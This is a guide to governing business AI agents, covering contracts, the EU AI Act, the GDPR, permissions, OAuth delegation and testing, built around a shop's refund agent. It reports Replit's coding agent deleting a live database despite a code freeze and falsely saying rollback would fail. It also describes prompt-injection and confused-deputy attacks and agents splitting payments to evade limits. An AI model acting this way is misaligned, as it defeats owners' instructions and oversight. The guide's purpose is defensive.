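The shop needs logs it can export. Each entry should show the time, model version, tool, amount and result, because the shop can't tell from a monthly summary why one customer received two refunds. The payment service should also keep its own record, so that the shop doesn't depend on the platform's account of an error the platform may have caused.

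Credentials should belong to the agent alone and cover only its task. If a payment provider offers only one key for a shop's whole account, the shop can't cut off the agent without also closing its checkout.

Notice of model changes gives the shop time to test them. For planned updates, thirty days' notice would be reasonable, with the right to stay on the old version during that time. A supplier can't wait that long to repair a security hole, so the shop should accept notice of urgent repairs at the time of the change.

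The supplier should report incidents, including attacks on other customers that could also work against the shop, quickly, say within 24 hours of discovery. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the data protection authority. If a supplier investigates for a week before telling anyone, its customers cannot protect themselves during that week.

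At the end of the contract, the supplier should return the shop's data, including the agent's memory, instructions and logs, in a format that other software can read. Otherwise the shop may keep a poor agent because leaving the supplier would mean losing two years of records.

A small shop may have to accept a supplier's standard terms. If the product lacks features the shop needs, IMDA suggests choosing another product, building the agent in-house or narrowing its task, for example by withholding sensitive data. The shop should also read the liability cap, since a cap of one year's fees may not cover the losses an agent can cause in a day.

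### The EU AI Act in a high-risk use

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role and by risk. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

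Classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. High-risk uses include safety functions in certain regulated products and the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if the system only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

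Judging refunds is not on the list, so the shop's own "high" rating for the refund agent is a management decision with no effect under the Act. An agent that ranks job applicants is a clearer example of a high-risk use, and the duties for it are divided as follows.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | States the intended purpose and determines whether it is high-risk | Keeps its use within the instructions |
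| Risk management | Identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life, including foreseeable misuse; tests against measures set beforehand | Makes sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Logging | Builds in automatic recording of events | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
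| Use and monitoring | Collects and analyses data on performance after release | Monitors the system; informs workers and the people its decisions concern |
| Serious incident | Reports to the authority, normally within 15 days and sooner in the gravest cases | Informs the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority |

The duties in the right-hand column come mainly from the European Commission's *Article 26*. If a deployer has reason to think that even correct use of the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. An employer therefore needs to know in advance who can switch off its recruitment agent.

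A few of these duties are harder to meet with agents. Foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so a provider can't assess the recruitment agent only on applications written by people. The six-month rule covers only logs that the deployer controls. If the supplier keeps all the logs, the employer may satisfy the rule and still have no evidence to show a rejected applicant. Oversight also requires knowledge of the work. X0PA, a recruitment software company among IMDA's cases, teaches its customers that its agents may misread unusual career paths, and leaves shortlisting and final selection to people.

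Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment agent that unlawfully rejects women could therefore cause a reportable incident even without a crash or a logged error.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

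An organisation that builds its own recruitment agent on a purchased model may be its provider from the start, since the definition includes putting a system into service for one's own use. An organisation that buys a finished agent normally begins as a deployer. Under Article 25, it takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
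- substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* describes an agent that summarises documents. Someone then connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. This new use is potentially high-risk. The software may be almost identical, but the organisation that repurposed it has to meet the provider's duties for risk management, documentation and assessment. Similarly, if the shop asked its refund agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging their creditworthiness, which is on the high-risk list.

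A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. *The Act*, an unofficial guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, warns that customised prompts, connected documents or further training can quietly shift responsibility. An instruction to give less weight to career breaks or part-time work might do so, but changing the greeting in a prompt is unlikely to.

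An organisation can protect itself by asking the provider to confirm in writing which changes its assessment covers. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A deployer should look for such a clause before repurposing a product. Changes that fall well short of triggering Article 25 will often still need fresh approval inside the organisation.

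### Dates now in force

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which many older guides still say start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026 and that it entered into force three days later. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

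| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, including the duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026; new prohibitions on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit |
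| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by EU safety law |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the two later dates, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the December 2026 date. *Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the deployer's duties under that article follow the same postponed timetable.

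The Omnibus also softened a duty that applies at every level of risk. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

A grace period covers high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. This helps agents less than most software because agents change so often. An employer that hurries to launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 could lose the grace period with the agent's first major redesign. Building in logging and oversight from the start makes more sense, since both are expensive to add later.

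### Data protection

Data protection law already applies in full, whatever the agent's risk class under the AI Act. The main French official guidance on agents is *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by CIANum (the government's advisory council on AI) and CNIL (the data protection regulator). Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes the note as exploratory, not prescriptive, so the note shows where the regulator sees problems but creates no new rules.

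The GDPR requires a controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller for refunds, and its platform supplier is normally a processor, so they need a contract that limits the supplier to the shop's instructions. If the supplier trains models on customers' messages for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. CIANum and CNIL acknowledge that chains of agents and outside services make these roles harder to identify, but maintain that there must still be an identifiable controller.

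Several GDPR principles translate directly into design choices. Purpose limitation means that a photograph a customer sends to prove a lamp broke should not later be used in a marketing profile. Data minimisation means giving the agent only the relevant order and message, even if connecting it to the whole mailbox would be easier. Accuracy is harder to maintain with several agents, because one may store a false suspicion of fraud and pass it to the others. CIANum and CNIL recommend giving each agent its own memory, with no automatic access to the others' memories.

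They also suggest that the user should be able to see, for each task, which personal data was involved, which agents and outside services took part, and what they exchanged and in what order. The same record would help the shop answer a customer who asks to see or correct personal data. Without it, the customer may not know which agent collected a fact or which company to ask.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision must be necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Refusing a $30 refund may not be significant enough to count, but it may deny the customer a legal right, so the shop should plan as though the article applies. The shop's purpose statement already forbids the agent to decline a request without offering human review, which is one of the safeguards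 the GDPR requires for automated decisions based on a contract or consent.

Adding a human reviewer does not automatically exempt a decision from the rule. CIANum and CNIL say human involvement must be real and able to influence the outcome. They cite the EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a credit score that lenders relied on heavily. If staff approved every recommendation within seconds for the 160 refunds a day between $100 and $500, they would have little real influence on the outcome.

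### Government guidance in Australia and Singapore

For government departments, Australia's technical standard and its addendum on agents work more like a binding internal instruction than a statute. They do not bind private companies. Singapore's voluntary framework is meant for any organisation that deploys agents there. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

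The advantage of the Australian approach is that a department must at least explain why it has not followed the standard. Singapore's document reaches far more organisations and can change quickly, having been revised twice within five months of launch, but a careless company can ignore it. This difference matters less when governments buy agents, because a department can require suppliers to meet the relevant parts by contract. For a private shop, both documents are mainly useful as evidence of what careful organisations do.

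### Liability after harm

Compliance with the AI Act does not settle who pays when an agent causes harm. The EU abandoned its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, and CIANum and CNIL note that ordinary French rules on fault, contracts and defective products still apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that may apply to an agent's provider at the same time, including the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

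That directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but it does not cover a business's purely financial losses. If a defective agent pays thousands of false claims, the shop has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

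Where liability depends on fault, a court is likely to ask what a company should have foreseen and what it did about it. The company's own risk assessments could become evidence on both questions. The shop has already recorded a high risk from messages sent by people who benefit from its agent's errors. If it launches the agent without a control for that risk, a claimant could use the assessment to show that the shop knew about the risk.

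## Setting permissions, identities and approval points

The shop has recorded a high risk from customers who benefit from the refund agent's mistakes, and a written instruction alone would not control it. IMDA prefers access controls, which make a forbidden action impossible, to prompts that only tell the agent not to take it. When no fixed rule can describe the risk, as with offensive wording in a reply, IMDA accepts that a filter built on another model may work better.

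The guiding rule is least privilege, which limits the agent to the access its current task needs. Bengio and colleagues call this one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus on agents, with similar advice from Singapore, the United States and China. They note, however, that it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

### From the purpose to a list of permissions

The product team starts from the purpose statement and lists every action the task requires. The refund agent has to read a customer's message, examine the photograph, find the order, check the delivery date, pay or decline the refund, reply to the customer and pass some cases to staff.

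The team then removes everything else. This takes work because tools usually come in bundles. A connector to a payment service may also let the agent change a customer's bank details or export a month of transactions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The team should also check whether the agent can use another tool to get around a limit. For example, an agent with a $100 limit on refunds may still be able to issue store credit for any amount.

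Next, the team separates read access from write access. The refund agent doesn't need to alter orders, so the team gives it a read-only database account. Read access needs limits too, because an agent that can read every customer's record can also leak them all.

The last three steps are to limit amounts and rates, isolate the agent's files and network, and choose which actions need approval. For the refund agent, the whole procedure produces these permissions:

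| System | The agent can | The agent cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | Read the order in the current case | Change an order or browse other customers' orders |
| Payment service | Refund up to $100 to the original payment method; pay up to $500 with a staff member's approval | Pay another account, pay more than the customer paid, or pay more than $500 |
| Email | Reply to the customer who wrote | Write to anyone else, delete messages or forward them |
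| Staff queue | Add a case with a recommendation | Approve or close a case |
| Files and web | Open the customer's photograph in a sealed workspace | Follow links or change its own logs |

The systems in the left-hand column enforce the limits. If the agent's own software enforced them, a fault in it could both remove a limit and trigger a payment.

### Limits on amount and rate

The payment service applies three limits to refunds that the agent pays without approval: $100 per refund, 10 refunds a minute, and $75,000 in any 24 hours. On an ordinary day the agent handles 1,800 small requests, an average of 1.25 a minute, worth $54,000 in total. The limits allow for a busy morning or a day when the total value of refunds is 39% higher than usual.

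If a fault made the agent pay $100 repeatedly at the full rate, it would cost $1,000 a minute, or $1.44 million a day. The daily cap would stop the payments after 75 minutes and limit the loss to $75,000.

The rate limit is still useful, because without it the agent might spend the whole $75,000 before anyone read the first alert. The cap also has to apply to any 24-hour period, not each calendar day. If it reset at midnight, a fault that began at 10:45 p.m. could cause the agent to pay out $75,000 by midnight and another $75,000 by 1:15 a.m.

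These limits don't catch every expensive fault. Even an agent that approved every small request would stay well below the cap. A customer could also avoid the $100 limit by splitting the claim for a $300 order into four. The payment service therefore adds up all refunds on one order and requires approval once they exceed $100.

A more predictable task allows a tighter cap. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent receives reference codes instead of names, salaries and account numbers, so a prompt injection can't extract those details from it. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, and IMDA's description includes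 no figures on errors or attacks.

### Isolating files, networks and live systems

Isolation limits the damage when another control fails. Bengio and colleagues report Anthropic's argument that an agent needs both file isolation, which keeps it from altering sensitive system files, and network isolation, which keeps it from sending data out. If only one is in place, a compromised agent can use the unrestricted route to escape it. OpenAI's Codex coding agent has network access switched off by default and can edit files only in its active workspace. OpenClaw can run directly on a person's computer with that person's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains control of the machine.

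The refund agent can connect only to the systems it needs. This prevents it from opening a malicious link in a customer's message, but also from checking a courier's tracking page, so the shop may allow that one site. The agent could still leak data by email, so it can read only the current order and reply only to the person who wrote to it.

An organisation should also isolate development from live systems. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was using Replit's coding agent in a 12-day experiment when it deleted his application's live production database, NDTV reported. According to Tom's Hardware, this happened during a code freeze, when the agent had explicit instructions not to make changes. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* explains that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production at the time, so an agent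 doing development work could destroy live data.

The agent's output also wrongly stated that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The application was only a demonstration, but according to heise, he lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. He also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published application uses a separate one.

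Separating the databases was the right remedy, because the freeze had depended on the agent following an instruction. But a faulty program written in development can still damage live data once somebody publishes it, so publishing needs its own approval. The shop keeps its development work separate in the same way, using credentials that the live payment service rejects and a copy of the order database that contains invented customers.

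### Choosing approval points

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when human approval is needed. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and adds that users may set their own thresholds.

The shop weighs stakes and reversibility together, as it did in its risk rating. If it applied each criterion separately, a person would have to approve all 1,800 small requests, because IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include payments and outgoing messages. The agent can make payments of up to $100 without approval, within the caps. A clerk must approve payments above $100 and up to $500, and staff handle larger ones. The agent can also refuse a claim without approval if it offers human review, because staff can reverse a refusal.

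Unusual behaviour needs a definition that a program can check. IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median. The shop requires approval for a customer's third refund in 90 days and for any case where the agent has tried to open an unrelated order. If these rules catch 2% of the small requests, staff must review 36 more cases a day, which takes three hours at five minutes each. The shop could add more triggers, but each would use staff time the agent was supposed to save.

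How long an approval lasts also matters. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent and another of IMDA's cases, reading a file needs no approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent approval saves many interruptions, but an approved command may no longer be harmless after it changes. For example, a developer might approve a command that fetches documentation, and a later version might also write a file. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a command looks suspicious, but this depends on its filter detecting the change. The shop avoids the problem by making each approval valid for one payment.

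A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For a $240 refund, the clerk sees the order, the photograph, the relevant policy clause and the agent's recommendation. If nobody answers, the payment stays on hold, in line with IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when approvers are unreachable. The organisation should monitor whether clerks stay attentive after months of such requests.

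### Why permission must be checked at each action

Ordinary software often checks permission once, when a person logs in or a program starts, and relies on that check for hours. This works tolerably for an employee whose duties change slowly, but an agent may start a new task every minute, and each task may bring in text from a stranger. Bengio and colleagues therefore advise developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity.

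The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on stored permissions, the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

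Before paying each refund, the shop's payment service checks that the agent is still active, the case is open, the order matches, the shop hasn't already refunded it, and the payment wouldn't break a limit. It runs these checks every time because the answers can change within minutes, for example if a clerk pays the same refund by hand. When the case closes, the agent loses access to that order, so a later prompt injection can't use that access.

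Frequent checks add a small delay, and if the checking service fails, the agent has to stop. These drawbacks are acceptable for payments. An agent that only searches public product pages could safely use a longer-lasting permission.

### An identity for the agent

The payment service can apply these rules only if it knows which agent is calling. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how existing internet standards can identify the agent. It is a working draft by authors from six companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, and may still change.

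Under the draft, each agent has exactly one unique identifier and credentials that prove cryptographically that the agent controls it. The credentials expire and should be short-lived, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. The draft rejects static API keys, the long fixed passwords that many programs use, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and because these keys do not prove who is calling and are hard to replace.

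The draft also forbids giving the model access to any credential. Ordinary software around the model holds the credentials and attaches them to requests, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal a password. An injection can still make the model request a harmful payment, which the software would send with a valid credential, so the payment limits remain necessary.

For most refunds, the agent acts for the shop and uses only its own identity. When it acts for a particular employee, the shop has to choose between impersonation and delegation, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines. Under impersonation, the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the person. If the refund agent used a clerk's password, for example, the log might show the agent's refunds as the clerk's. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its credentials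 show that it represents someone else.

IMDA advises that people should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. Under this rule, a clerk who may approve payments of up to $500 can't authorise an agent to pay $800.

### One delegated refund, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a person without learning that person's password. Suppose a clerk has decided to approve a $240 refund and asks the agent to pay it. In the flow that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the request would proceed as follows:

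1. The agent sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server, the service that issues permissions, with a request for one $240 refund on one order.
2. The clerk logs in there, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
3. The server sends the agent a code through the browser.
4. The agent returns the code to the server and proves its own identity with its own credential. A thief who had copied only the code would fail at this step.
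5. The server issues an access token, a piece of data that identifies the clerk, the agent, the payment service and the permitted action, and contains an expiry time.
6. The software around the model attaches the token to the payment request.
7. The payment service checks the token, the order and the amount, then pays or refuses. Its log shows both the clerk and the agent.

Several programs inside the payment service may handle the request. If they all pass the access token along, an attacker who finds it in a log might use it for another payment. The service can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only for one transaction with fixed details. The transaction token won't work if someone changes the amount from $240 to $2,400.

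An "approve" button in the agent's own chat window can't replace this process. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues require the agent to turn a click on that button into a formal authorisation from the server, because a faulty agent could otherwise report an approval that nobody gave. If the clerk is away from the browser, the server can send a request to the clerk's phone, but they concede that the existing protocol for this fits poorly when confirmation is needed partway through a task.

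### Several users and sub-agents

This process works well for one person and one agent. IMDA points out that current systems struggle when an agent serves people with different permissions. Suppose clerks and fraud investigators share a chat channel with the refund agent. An investigator asks about a customer, and the agent uses the investigator's authority to fetch confidential notes. It then posts its answer in the channel, where every clerk can read it, even though the clerks have no right to see the notes.

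The shop has the agent answer investigators privately and keeps a separate memory for each group. This takes more work to set up and prevents some useful sharing. Limiting the agent to the access that everyone in the channel shares would also protect the notes, but it would make the agent nearly useless to the investigator.

Token exchange lets a service trade a token for one with narrower access. Jones and colleagues give an example in which the new token works at a single backend service for one minute. The refund agent could obtain a similar token that lets its photograph sub-agent open one image. But if that sub-agent calls an image-checking agent at another company, the last service in the chain needs a record of who authorised the original request and which agents passed it on.

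The standard allows a token to list earlier actors. However, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has no common rules for preserving and checking that list over several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) identifies a similar gap between organisations, where different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone. Both documents are drafts, so a deployer can't assume that its suppliers support either solution.

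Cancelling a token is also unreliable. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, so the new token may still work after the old one is cancelled. The shop therefore gives sub-agents one-minute tokens and does not let them start other sub-agents. This sacrifices some flexibility, but the shop can trace every action through at most two agents. Permanently revoking an agent's credentials is part of retirement.

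### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attack that combines many of these weaknesses. An organisation uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and communicate with vendors. An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses it to gain the agent's much greater powers. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, because a trusted program uses its authority for somebody who lacks it.

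The agencies tell the story in the left-hand column. The right-hand column matches each event with a control that could have interrupted it.

| What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|
| To save effort, the organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Permission to read contracts but not change them, and to pay only approved vendors |
| It reviews the permissions only at deployment | A check at every action, and access that expires with each purchase |
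| Other agents begin to trust the procurement agent's output | A check of that output against the original contract or order |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool and inherits the agent's privileges | A separate identity and an isolated environment for the tool |
| Crafted requests make the agent change contracts and approve payments | Spending caps, and human approval for changed contracts and large payments |
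| The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent acted | Logs that also show the tool and the person behind each request |

In a related example from the agencies, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent has permission to delete the logs and does so. Delegation would prevent this because the system would check the insider's authority as well as the agent's.

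Delegation gives less protection against the compromised purchasing tool. If the tool inserts a false invoice while the agent is working for the finance director, the request carries the director's authority. The organisation then depends on the approved vendor list, the cap and a person who compares the invoice with the contract.

The refund agent is in a similar position with every customer. Customers can't take money from the shop's account themselves, but any of them can message an agent that can. They have no authority over the account to delegate, so the shop has to limit what the agent can do in response to their messages. Because refunds go only to the original payment method and never exceed the original price, a successful fraudster can at most keep the goods and get back what they paid.

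### What tight limits cost

Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. A daily cap of $60,000 instead of $75,000 would reduce the largest loss from a runaway fault by $15,000, but the agent would stop whenever the day's refunds went more than 11% above normal. About 100 customers would then have to wait for staff for every further $3,000 in refunds.

Limiting an agent's information also has drawbacks, although they are harder to measure. Stability Solutions, a software company in IMDA's framework, gives its internal agents as much information as possible. When engineers plan an upgrade, the agents can warn them about marketing events that it might disrupt, which an agent limited to engineering files could not do. The company's public-facing agent receives only selected data, and employees check messages from outsiders before the agent sees them. This difference is sensible because strangers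 can write to the public agent, but the manual check would be impractical for 2,000 refund requests a day.

People also bypass limits that hinder their work. A clerk may lend the agent a password, or a developer may copy the live database because the test data are too poor to reproduce a fault. These workarounds are usually worse than a slightly wider official permission, since they leave no accurate record and seldom expire. Bengio and colleagues cite Huawei Cloud's warning to OpenClaw users not to save time by granting permissions with a single click.

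Quick temporary access gives people less reason to do this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, which the system issues when somebody needs them. A developer could get an hour's read access to one faulty order, with the owner's approval, instead of copying the whole database. The shop should also count the legitimate actions its limits block. If the payment service rejects 40 valid refunds a day for the same reason, that is evidence for changing the limit at the next stage of the rollout.

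An agent may also find another route to its goal when a limit blocks the first one. The agencies warn that agents can bypass instructions and combine tools in unexpected ways. If the refund agent can't pay $150, it might try two payments of $75. The limit on total refunds for each order stops the second payment, and the agent's instructions tell it to pass the case to staff after one rejection. In case the agent doesn't follow that instruction, the payment service also suspends its access to the order until a clerk reviews it.

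## Testing an agent before launch

Payment limits can't separate deserved small refunds from undeserved ones, so before launch the shop needs to estimate how often the agent makes the errors that those limits let through. It also needs to confirm that the limits work when the agent reaches them.

### From the purpose statement to a test plan

Testers should write at least one test for each line of the purpose statement. The refund agent may get at most 1% of its decisions on small requests wrong, so the testers need a large set of requests whose correct answers they already know. The agent must never pay a refund without a matching order, so the set includes requests with cancelled orders and mistyped order numbers. The statement also requires a separate error count for each language, so the set needs enough requests in each one.

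IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows rules, uses its tools correctly and handles errors. It also recommends testing agents together as well as individually. The shop's plan includes these five tests and a sixth for prompt injection.

| What to test | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | A lamp arrived broken, and the photograph matches the order | The agent pays the right amount once and tells the customer |
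| Compliance with rules | A customer asks for a third refund in 90 days | The agent waits for approval before paying |
| Tool use | A customer has bought the same lamp twice | The agent opens and refunds the right order |
| Recovery from errors | The payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost | The agent checks for a payment before trying again |
| Prompt injection | A photograph contains the words "approved by staff" | The agent ignores the words and judges the claim |
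| Other agents | The photograph sub-agent describes the wrong product | The agent notices the mismatch and passes the case to staff |

Testers who check only the final result will miss many broken rules. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks and scored both the outcome and the process. On the banking tasks, the agents reached the right outcome in 94% of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 6%. In telecommunications, the figures were 67% and 26%. Strict process rules can widen this gap, so the shop should decide beforehand which deviations matter (such as skipping an approval) and which do not (such as looking at the photograph before the order).

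An agent can also make the right decision and fail to carry it out. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts per model at each task. In half of the tasks, the agent received a single assignment and no further messages from the user. The agents made an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts at these tasks, but left required actions unfinished in 173 of them. One task was to correct a customer's account after some returned payments. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agents deducted the same fees twice, once in calculating the credit and again as a separate charge. Each step looked plausible alone, so testers should check the final balance against the correct one as well as examine each tool call.

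Tests for data leaks work better as conversations than as single questions. In one of IMDA's cases, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and moved gradually towards forbidden subjects over several messages. They compared the replies with those given to authorised accounts. The shop can do the same by logging in to one customer's account and asking about another customer's order.

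Testers should also record each step the agent takes. In a trial by Google and the Singapore government, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included irrelevant personal details. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received, so the developers knew which instruction to correct.

### Fixed checks, model judges and people

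A fixed check is a short program that compares what happened with what should have happened. For example, it might test whether the payment service received one refund of $30 for the right order. Fixed checks are cheap to run and consistent, but they can reject a valid solution that the programmer didn't foresee. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, an agent could correct an account with one credit of $204 or with two credits, one of $121 and one of $83, so a check that accepted only one of these corrections would wrongly reject the other.

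Fixed checks can also be too lenient. Another task required agents to divide $40,000 among three recipients. Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 paid out exactly the right total every time, so a check on the total would have passed all 16 of their attempts, but they got the shares wrong in 15. Even established tests need repairs. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a new version of a customer service benchmark in use since June 2024, includes users' corrections to its existing tasks.

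A second model can judge what is hard to check with a program, such as whether the agent gave a customer clear reasons for a refusal. Rupawalla had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 score the same attempts, and on the multi-turn tasks they agreed on 96.4% of the criteria that needed judgement. Agreement doesn't prove that a score is correct, since two models can make the same mistake. Both judges were also among the models under test. Opus had the highest average score on the multi-turn tasks when Sol was the judge, but Gemini was very slightly ahead when Opus was. A judge also reads the customer's messages, so a prompt injection that works on the agent may work on the judge too.

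People understand context better, but they make careless errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) asked four people to answer each of 315 questions intended to be easy. Only 80.3% of the individual answers were right. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 errors to the people and four to the questions.

All three methods depend on correct reference answers. Kelly and colleagues dropped the questions that people often got wrong, then audited the remaining 251 and their variants. They discarded another 115 questions for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and unreliable scoring. A shop that writes its test cases quickly should expect similar problems.

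The shop uses fixed checks for payments, amounts and approvals. Two trained reviewers decide independently whether each claim deserves a refund, without seeing the agent's decision, and a third settles disagreements. If the reviewers disagreed on 3% of claims and nobody settled those disagreements, the shop couldn't verify that the agent met an error limit of 1%.

A model judges the wording of the replies, and the reviewers check a sample of the replies it passes and of those it fails. Kelly and colleagues used another model to recheck the answers their judge had marked wrong, and it rated only 3% of them as arguably correct. They didn't report a similar check of the answers marked correct. Wrongly passing a reply is the more serious error before a launch, because it hides a fault that will reach customers.

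### Single tries and consistent success

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight independent tries (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). A score from one try per task does not measure this consistency. A score that counts any success among several tries is even less useful to a shop, because a customer requesting a refund does not get several attempts.

Kelly and colleagues compared how often models succeed on a single try with how often they succeed consistently on simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. Their final test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details. They gave 18 models six tries at every question, without tools. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average for those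 five fell to 85.8%. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistent success.

Scores would have been even lower if errors had been independent. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try rate was 97.8%, so sixteen independent tries would all succeed about 70% of the time. Its actual result was 92.4% because errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Testers can find consistent errors by trying many different cases, but they have to repeat the same case to find intermittent ones.

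These percentages don't estimate how often an agent will fail at work, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had failed, and the test involves no tools or conversation. But visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and partly hidden objects were a recurring cause, so the shop should test the refund agent on many photographs of damaged goods, including badly framed ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on consistent success at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at a low one, so if the shop tests the agent at a high setting and then launches it at a lower one, the test results no longer apply.

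Agents score much lower on longer tasks with tools. In the multi-turn half of Bank-World, they work with a simulated bank employee who supplies information, grants or refuses approvals, and changes instructions. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every requirement.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks passed 8 times out of 8 | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
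| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 5 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 1 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

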